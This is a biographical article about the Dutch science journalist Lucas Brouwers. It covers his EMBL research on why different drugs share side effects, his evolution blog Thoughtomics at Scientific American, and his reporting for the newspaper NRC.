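# Lucas Brouwers: from biology to science journalism at NRC

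## Training in molecular biology and a study of drug side effects

Lucas Brouwers is a Dutch science journalist who trained in molecular biology and bioinformatics. He wrote Thoughtomics, an English-language blog about evolution, and joined the science staff of NRC, where he covered biology and medicine as of July 2014. NRC is a national Dutch daily formed in 1970 by the merger of an Amsterdam and a Rotterdam newspaper. It was called NRC Handelsblad when Brouwers arrived and shortened its name to NRC in 2022. A staff journalist at a Dutch newspaper is called a *redacteur*, which is usually translated as "editor" but does not necessarily mean someone in charge of a desk.

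Bioinformatics is the use of computation to analyse biological data such as gene sequences and protein networks. Bioinformaticians often work with data that other laboratories have published, as Brouwers did in his own research.

In *Welcome to Thoughtomics!*, an undated post introducing his blog, Brouwers wrote that he had taken an MSc at Radboud University in Nijmegen and then decided that a career in science was not for him. He gave no reason in the post. According to EMBL's *Pathways* (2014), an alumni profile by the journalist Adam Gristwood, he had kept a blog and taken on other writing projects as a student, and had a portfolio of articles by the time he had to choose.

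Brouwers did research for his master's degree at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Heidelberg, Germany. EMBL is an intergovernmental research institute, founded in 1974 and funded by its member states, and Heidelberg is its main site. He worked in the group of Peer Bork, who had entered bioinformatics when the field was young and who led EMBL's Structural and Computational Biology Unit from 2001 to 2021. Bork's main subjects included protein interaction networks and the ways drugs act on proteins, according to EMBL's obituary, *Remembering Peer Bork (1963—2026)* (2026). Brouwers's research combined these two subjects.

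### Why two drugs share side effects

In July 2011 the journal PLoS ONE published *Network Neighbors of Drug Targets Contribute to Drug Side-Effect Similarity*, with Brouwers as first author and Bork as the last of five. The paper probably came out of the master's research, since Bork's group worked on the subject and the authors gave his unit at EMBL as an address. Brouwers, Iskar and colleagues investigated why different drugs can produce the same unwanted effects. The question has practical importance, since almost 30% of drug candidates fail during clinical trials because of toxicity or safety concerns.

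A drug works by binding to proteins in the body, called its targets. Most drugs also bind proteins other than the intended one. Two drugs that bind the same protein can cause the same side effects. But proteins also work in chains and clusters, where one passes a signal or a half-finished molecule to the next. Blocking one protein in a chain may therefore have much the same effect as blocking its neighbor, so drugs with no target in common may also cause similar side effects.

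Earlier work had relied on the shared-target explanation. In 2008 Campillos and colleagues, including Bork, linked drugs that cause similar adverse reactions to look for unknown targets. According to *Network based elucidation of drug response*, which reviews this line of research, they predicted that three drugs for the nervous system (pergolide, paroxetine and fluoxetine) share a target with rabeprazole, a drug against stomach ulcers and acid reflux, and then confirmed the prediction in laboratory tests. Inferring a shared target from similar side effects would fail wherever neighbouring proteins, rather than a common one, caused the similarity. Nobody had systematically measured how often that happens, and Brouwers and his co-authors set out to do so.

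### Data and method

The study was entirely computational and required three kinds of data: which proteins each drug binds, which side effects it has, and which proteins are close to each other.

For the targets, Brouwers and colleagues combined three existing databases, DrugBank, Matador and PDSP Ki, and kept only reasonably strong binding. They threw out proteins that break down or carry many different drugs, such as the cytochrome enzymes and albumin, a protein in the blood. Such proteins would have linked drugs to one another for reasons that have little to do with what the drugs do in the body. This left 781 drugs and 1,245 targets, with 6,036 links between them, or nearly eight targets per drug. (The paper also gives a figure of 827 drugs for the pairwise comparisons.)

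The side effect data came from package inserts, the leaflets that accompany medicines. Software extracted the complaints and mapped them onto a standard medical vocabulary, so that closely related terms would count as related even if manufacturers had worded them differently. Each pair of drugs then received a score for the side effects they shared. Rare side effects counted for more than common ones, because a shared common side effect, such as headache, is weak evidence that two drugs are alike. The score also accounted for side effects that tend to occur together. The team treated a pair as similar if its p-value, the probability of chance alone producing a resemblance at least that strong, was 0.10 or lower.

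They used STRING to determine the distances between proteins. This database gives each link between two proteins a confidence score. It links proteins that physically touch or that have a functional connection, for instance because they take part in the same pathway. Some links are predictions or rest on what biologists know about other species.

Some proteins have far more links in STRING than others, so the team normalised the raw scores. They divided the confidence score of each link by the sum of the two proteins' average link scores. If one protein's links average 0.3 and the other's 0.2, a link between them needs a confidence of 0.5 to reach a normalised score of 1, which means that it is twice as strong as is typical for the two proteins. When two drugs had several targets each, the team used the score of the highest-scoring pair of targets. Drugs with a score of 1 or more were considered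 to be in the same network neighbourhood.

The team first confirmed that this score was related to side effects. Given a random pair of drugs with similar side effects and a random pair without, the score ranks the similar pair higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The raw STRING scores did almost as well (70%), but 29.8% of the top 500 pairs by normalised score had similar side effects, compared with only 5.7% of the top 500 by raw score. A parallel test found no significant relation between the score and similar therapeutic effects.

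### From 1,534 pairs to 89

The team had target and network data for 1,534 pairs of drugs with similar side effects. In 726 of these pairs, or 47.3%, the two drugs hit the same network neighbourhood. From this count alone, the team could have reported that neighbouring proteins account for almost half of all shared side effects.

That would have been a mistake, because drugs have many targets. Two drugs can act on neighbouring proteins and also share a third target, which is then the simpler explanation. Once Brouwers and colleagues removed every pair with a known shared target, only 101 of the 726 pairs remained.

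Some of these 101 might still share a target that nobody had yet discovered. Drugs with similar chemical structures tend to bind the same proteins, so the team removed 4 pairs whose structures overlapped by 80% or more. Proteins with similar sequences tend to bind the same drugs, and on that ground they removed another 9. The result they reported is 89 pairs, or 5.8% of the 1,534. (Taking 4 and 9 from 101 gives 88. The caption to their diagram has 12 removals, which does give 89, and the slip hardly changes the percentage.)

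Shared targets, by comparison, could explain at least 986 pairs, or 64%. The older assumption therefore held up rather well, and the authors concluded that researchers who infer a common target from common side effects will seldom be misled by neighbouring proteins. Neither explanation covers some 30% of the similar pairs. Other mechanisms the authors listed, such as dosage effects or a failure of the body to break the drug down, may account for some of these.

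The abstract describes side-effect similarities "caused by" neighbouring targets, but the authors counted only how often neighbouring targets and similar side effects occurred in the same pair of drugs. Some of the 89 pairs may therefore be coincidences, because neighbouring targets were very common in the data. Of the 25,263 pairs of drugs above the threshold, only the 726 already mentioned, about 3%, also had similar side effects. The authors concluded that closeness in the network is a poor way to predict similarities that nobody has noticed yet.

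The drugs in these 89 pairs tended to act on proteins with few partners, two or fewer on average. Brouwers and his co-authors took this to mean that the proteins sit in linear stretches of the network, where each step depends on the one before. Disrupting either of two neighbouring proteins in such a stretch would therefore have similar effects. A protein with dozens of partners takes part in many processes, so a drug that acts on it may disturb different ones from a drug that acts on its neighbour.

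### Disulfiram and isoniazid

Many of the 89 pairs were unsurprising because both drugs came from the same family and worked in similar ways, as with the glucocorticoids (anti-inflammatory hormones) and the tricyclic antidepressants. The authors were more interested in pairs of drugs prescribed for unrelated conditions, and their main example was disulfiram and isoniazid.

Disulfiram makes people sensitive to alcohol. Isoniazid treats tuberculosis and also acts as an antidepressant. Both can damage the liver and affect the nerves and brain, causing side effects such as inflamed nerves, eye pain and psychosis. Doctors had long suspected that the two drugs interact. The presumed reason was that both act on the same liver enzyme, cytochrome P450 2E1. The team had left this enzyme's class out of its target data.

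The network pointed to another connection. Both drugs interfere with butanoate metabolism, a set of reactions that overlaps with the handling of GABA, one of the brain's main signalling molecules. They do so at different points:

- Isoniazid leads to a shortage of pyridoxine, a form of vitamin B6. Two enzymes need pyridoxine to work: glutamic acid decarboxylase, which makes GABA, and GABA transaminase, which breaks it down.
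- Disulfiram inhibits GABA transaminase directly, along with a further enzyme involved in the breakdown of GABA.

Brouwers and colleagues suggested that this common disturbance might explain why the two drugs have similar effects on the nervous system. They based this hypothesis on the network and on older studies of each drug, and did no experiment to test it. Unlike the liver enzyme, it would explain why patients taking either drug alone might develop the same neurological complaints.

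Their example from Parkinson's disease is a pair of drugs, pergolide and tolcapone. Pergolide imitates dopamine, the signalling molecule that patients lack, while tolcapone blocks an enzyme that breaks dopamine down. The drugs bind different proteins, but both prolong or increase dopamine activity, and their shared side effects include hallucinations, memory loss and diarrhoea.

### How far to trust the 5.8%

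Brouwers and his co-authors urged caution about the figure, which they thought was more likely too low than too high. Their method counted only direct neighbours, so it missed pairs of drugs that hit the same pathway three steps apart. The map of human protein interactions was also far from complete in 2011, even with links borrowed from other species, and each new link discovered could turn a pair of drugs that seemed unrelated into neighbours. They expected other measurements, such as changes in gene activity, to pick up disturbances that their method had missed.

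Incomplete knowledge of drug targets has the opposite effect and tends to inflate the 5.8%. A pair counted towards that figure only if the two drugs had no known target in common, and nobody had a complete list of the proteins that any of these drugs bind. Discovering a shared target would move a pair from the 5.8% to the 64%. The checks on chemical structure and protein sequence caught the most likely cases, but they could not catch two dissimilar drugs that bind the same protein, as the 2008 study had found with pergolide and rabeprazole.

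## Thoughtomics and the years of science blogging

Thoughtomics existed before Scientific American, the popular science magazine, began hosting it in 2011. In December 2010 five of its posts were among the entries for Open Laboratory, a yearly anthology of writing from science blogs. *Open Laboratory 2010* (2010), the list of all submissions, has many hundreds of posts, so an entry was no great distinction, but the titles give an idea of the early blog. One is "Living fossils don't exist…". Others concern crabs and colliding continents, graffiti and poetry in a synthetic genome, and a nerve poison from cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) that evolved billions of years ago. The fifth is about Bashford Dean, an expert on both medieval armour and fossil fish.

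Brouwers also wrote a post called "We all need (a little bit of) sex" for the magazine's Guest Blog. For about a week in June 2011, he was one of its most frequent writers.

### Nine posts from Lindau

Every year Nobel laureates travel to Lindau, a town in southern Germany, to lecture to and talk with young scientists. Brouwers's author page at *Scientific American* has nine posts from the meeting. They date from 2011: five of them appear in a copy of the magazine's *Guest Blog* archived on 29 June of that year, next to other writers' reports on the 61st Lindau meeting.

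Some posts reported on lectures. Ada Yonath, who worked out the structure of the ribosome, the part of the cell that makes proteins, compared her research to climbing Everest and repeatedly finding a higher summit behind the one she had reached. To determine the structure, she first had to make ribosome crystals, which the usual methods could not produce. Brouwers drew readers in with the story's oddest detail, that a paper about polar bears gave her early evidence that ribosomes can crystallise. He picked out the question of how matter becomes complex from the chemist Jean-Marie Lehn's lecture. Lehn's answer was self-organisation, and Brouwers gave the example of a microscopic cylinder that assembles itself from three linear molecules, four flat ones and 12 ions.

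He came up with the ideas for other posts himself. For "Sentences That Win Nobel Prizes" he reread key papers by the laureates who were coming to Lindau and picked the sentence from each that best represented the prize-winning work. He warned readers that the exercise was slightly absurd, since no single sentence or paper can capture a scientific advance. He also returned to evolution, which was not the meeting's main subject, by interviewing Jonathan Carlson, a computer scientist at Microsoft who studied how HIV adapts to the people it infects.

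### The move to Scientific American

The magazine launched a blog network on 5 July 2011, with 39 new blogs, including Thoughtomics, alongside the eight it already had. In Scientific American's *Introducing* (2011), the editor who built the network said he had looked at thousands of science blogs over nine months, followed about 200 of them daily, and invited about 42 people. His invitation is better evidence of Brouwers's standing as a blogger than the anthology list, because he had read a large part of the field and turned most of it down. He introduced Brouwers as a writer who covered mainly evolution, usually from a molecular or bioinformatics angle.

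The editor wanted to end the distinction between blogging and journalism and thought of the bloggers as permanent correspondents. But their posts carry a notice that the views are the author's and not necessarily those of Scientific American.

Brouwers's welcome post is undated, but it must come from the network's first days. On his author page it appears just before "The end of E. coli", which Scientific American's *Wow! What a week!* (2011) listed on 8 July as his first contribution. He already had a job in journalism by then. He told his new readers that he wrote about biology for a Dutch daily newspaper, which he did not name.

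Brouwers explained in the welcome post that he had chosen evolution as his subject because it fascinated him that it happens everywhere and all the time. He gave examples that many people would not associate with evolution, such as drug resistance in hospital bacteria, the wiring of the brain and the origins of cancer. This broad view of evolution let Thoughtomics cover almost any part of biology.

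The name Thoughtomics is a joke about how biologists use the ending "-ome" for a complete set. A genome is all of an organism's genes, and a proteome is all its proteins. A "thoughtome" would be all the thoughts of a single organism, in this case Brouwers.

His friend Joep Gerrits, an artist, made the banner as a tribute to a sketch in one of Charles Darwin's notebooks. Darwin had written "I think" on the page and drawn a small branching tree below it. Branches with marked ends stand for living species, and unmarked ones for extinct species. Brouwers called this the first depiction of evolution as a branching process, but the French naturalist Lamarck had printed a branching diagram of animal descent in 1809, and Darwin had made smaller attempts a few pages earlier in the same notebook. Brouwers was more interested in the two decades Darwin then took to gather the evidence he wanted before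 publishing *On the Origin of Species*. He concluded that in science one thought is never enough.

In his welcome post, Brouwers warned readers that English was not his first language and invited them to point out spelling and grammar errors. In the short biography below his posts, he also asked them to call out any mistakes he might make.

### How penguins reached Africa

In *Penguins colonized Africa. Thrice.* Brouwers reported on a 2011 study by the palaeontologists Daniel Ksepka and Daniel Thomas. Africa has one living penguin species, the Blackfooted Penguin, but palaeontologists have dug up four extinct ones there. Either a single group reached Africa long ago and split into several species, or different species arrived separately.

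Before giving the answer, Brouwers explained how to tell whether Africa's penguins descend from one group of settlers or several. If they are more closely related to each other than to penguins elsewhere, they probably descend from one group. If their closest relatives all live outside Africa, their ancestors more likely arrived separately. He compared a single arrival to those of Darwin's finches on the Galápagos and the lemurs of Madagascar, where the descendants of one colonising species took up different ways of life and diverged.

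Ksepka and Thomas reconstructed the family tree by comparing bones. Only two of the four extinct species, the large *Nucleornis* and the smaller *Inguza*, had skeletons complete enough to use. From small differences between the bones, the researchers concluded that these two and the Blackfooted Penguin are not closely related and that each colonised Africa independently. The "thrice" in Brouwers's headline covers these three of the five known species. The other two could raise the number. Brouwers mentioned that they were missing from the analysis, but did not say what this meant for his headline.

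He then asked how the birds got there. Two South Atlantic currents could have carried them from South America, and Brouwers called the currents a "penguin conveyor belt", a phrase he borrowed from Ksepka. The currents took their present course about 20 million years ago, which would explain why penguins reached Africa some 30 million years after they spread to the other southern continents.

The fossils are less useful for explaining the extinctions. Few survive from the time between the older species and the Blackfooted Penguin, whose oldest remains are about 300,000 years old, and Brouwers wrote that nobody really knows how long the older species lasted. He quoted Ksepka's suggestion that a falling sea level joined small islands to the mainland and let predators reach the nests, and presented it only as a possible cause.

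Brouwers told all this as an adventure story, with pioneers, false starts and penguins that "didn't give up". The birds were carried across the ocean by a current, not by determination, but his account of the science was careful. He wrote that the African penguins are not closely related, which the bones can show. Ksepka's own university, NC State, was less careful when it announced in *Into Africa, Via the Penguin Conveyor Belt* that they "aren't evolutionarily related", which cannot be true of any two penguins.

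### What cells do with a spare gene

*How to tame duplicated genes* is closer to Brouwers's own training, but its subject was harder to write about because it has no animals in it. He began by describing cell division as a dance in which chromosomes find their partners, exchange pieces of DNA and part again. When two partners do not line up properly, one can receive more DNA than it loses. If the extra piece contains a gene, that chromosome now has two copies of it.

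Biologists have long regarded accidental gene duplications as a source of new genes. One copy keeps doing the original job, so the other can mutate and occasionally gain a useful new function. But two identical genes also produce twice as much protein, and the surplus may form toxic clumps or bind to the wrong proteins. Brouwers asked how a cell copes with the extra protein.

He took the answer from a 2011 paper by Andrew Ying-Fei Chang and Ben-Yang Liao, two researchers in Taiwan. They found that in mice and humans, duplicated genes carry more methyl groups (small chemical tags) than genes without a duplicate. Brouwers compared the tags to signposts on top of the DNA that leave its information unchanged. The tags allow the DNA to coil more tightly and hinder the proteins that read a gene, and both effects make the gene less active. When both copies are less active, the total amount of protein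 returns to normal.

The post's main puzzle is that methyl groups look like a poor way to control genes that have existed in duplicate for millions of years, because a cell can remove the groups fairly easily. This surprised Chang and Liao too. Brouwers found a possible explanation in their earlier work. Once each copy produces only part of the protein, the cell needs both. He compared the copies to spare tyres that have become essential. That would explain why species from yeast to humans still have pairs of old genes that do the same job. Brouwers concluded that duplication can burden a genome with needless complexity as well as supply it with raw material.

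The evidence he described is a correlation. One would expect duplicated genes to have more methyl groups if cells used these groups to restore the balance, but the difference alone does not show that duplication caused it. Brouwers presented the rebalancing as fact but was more guarded about the long-term consequences, which he called a scenario. He gave no figures, so a reader could not tell how large the difference was.

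Both posts contain slips of the kind he had asked readers to report. He called the smaller fossil penguin *Inguza demersus* instead of *Inguza predemersus*. He also left the word "more" out of the sentence about methyl groups, which states the study's main finding.

### Other posts, and the end of the blog

Brouwers's other posts from the network covered many areas of biology, with titles that mention coconuts, sea lettuce, the Black Death, a long-lost relative of ticks and a protein that makes sour things taste sweet. "Breaking a protein in order to fix it" is about molecular biology. "Where does milk come from?" may be a rerun, since he said in the welcome post that he had written about the origin of milk on the earlier blog. He posted "MolBio Carnival #16!" on 7 November 2011, according to *Stories by Lucas Brouwers*. A blog carnival was a collection of links to recent posts on one subject,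 which bloggers took turns hosting.

Six posts from Thoughtomics were entered for the next anthology, according to the list in Scientific American's *Open Laboratory 2011*. They included the one about penguins and "We Are Nobody: Contingency and Convergence in Evolution", whose title refers to an old argument among biologists. Contingency is the role of chance events in evolution, and convergence is the tendency of separate lineages to evolve similar solutions.

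On 5 July 2012, the network's first anniversary, Brouwers thanked his readers in *The floor is yours!* and asked them who they were. He could count their clicks and shares but didn't know why they came, so he asked whether they were scientists, how they had found the blog and what else he should cover. Scientific American's *And now we're One!* (2012) records that bloggers across the network asked silent readers to introduce themselves that day. Brouwers's post also contains his plainest account of why he blogged. He wrote that it was "loads of fun", that he liked his own style, and that he could choose his subjects and had full editorial control, with no editors hacking at his text.

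This is his latest post with a known date, though it contains no farewell and he may well have written more. The blog formally left the network about two and a half years later, probably in December 2014, when the magazine cut the network back. *A Farewell to Peers*, a post by McKissick, Mellow and Monoyios, three bloggers who stayed, listed Thoughtomics among 23 departing blogs. Some of the bloggers had chosen to leave and the magazine had dropped others, but the post does not specify which happened to Brouwers.

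## Reporting for NRC: beats, working method and present position

Brouwers got into newspaper journalism through an internship at NRC Handelsblad. He told EMBL in July 2014 that he had arrived thinking he understood science well, then discovered how small and specialised his own area was and had to take a broader view. The paper published some of his stories, liked them, and eventually hired him full time as a "biology and medicine editor". "Editor" almost certainly translates *redacteur*, a staff journalist.

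He gave no dates for any of this, but he was already writing about biology for a Dutch daily when his blog moved to Scientific American in July 2011. That paper was probably NRC, the only newspaper he mentioned to EMBL. If so, he had started there by that summer, when his study of drug side effects came out.

Evolution remained one of his favourite subjects at the newspaper. In 2014, his recent stories included ones on the origin of the sabre-toothed tiger's teeth, the intelligence of Neanderthals and the extreme longevity of some animals. Another explained why hermit crabs, which love peanut snacks, can smell them only when it is wet.

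For a story about genetic tests sold directly to consumers, he interviewed his grandmother, who had taken one. He wanted to find out what people can and cannot deduce from such a test, but the EMBL profile does not give his answer.

In a typical week he wrote, planned, did interviews and sometimes reported from the field. One assignment took him to a research station in Antarctica, where he scrambled over icy rocks as Adélie penguins watched. He said one of the best things about the job was briefly experiencing the lives of scientists in many fields, often in extraordinary situations. He also enjoyed scientific quarrels, and thought heated discussions over theories helped make these stories absorbing.

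He advised new science writers to follow their curiosity, and said that someone who gets excited by every embryology paper has found a great subject. He also told them to practise and to keep going if their first attempts were horrible. He thought writing would help even researchers who decide against it as a career, because it forces them to organise their thoughts and to reason. His own internship suggests a limit to following curiosity, since enthusiasm for one field had not prepared him to cover science as a whole.

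### Position after 2014

The latest dated description of his job is from October 2015, in Improbable Research's *Lucas Brouwers joins the Hair Club for Science Journalists (LFFFHCfSJ)*. The club is a joke, but the notice lists him as a science journalist at NRC Handelsblad in Amsterdam, and in it he described himself as a science writer specialised in biology and evolution. He didn't mention medicine, but this is poor evidence that he had stopped covering it, because he wrote only a few lines about his beard.

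It is unclear whether Brouwers still works at NRC, and in what role. Searches found no newer job title. NRC has a weekly science podcast, *Onbehaarde Apen* ("Hairless Apes"), in which two presenters talk with the paper's science staff. NRC's notes for the eight episodes from 25 February to 15 April 2026 do not list him as a presenter or guest, although three of the episodes were on biology or medicine (apes learning human language, a drug-resistant fungus and proton therapy for cancer). His absence means little, because a staff journalist could easily miss eight episodes in a row of a podcast that had 410 by early April 2026, according to Rephonic's directory entry, *NRC Onbehaarde Apen*.
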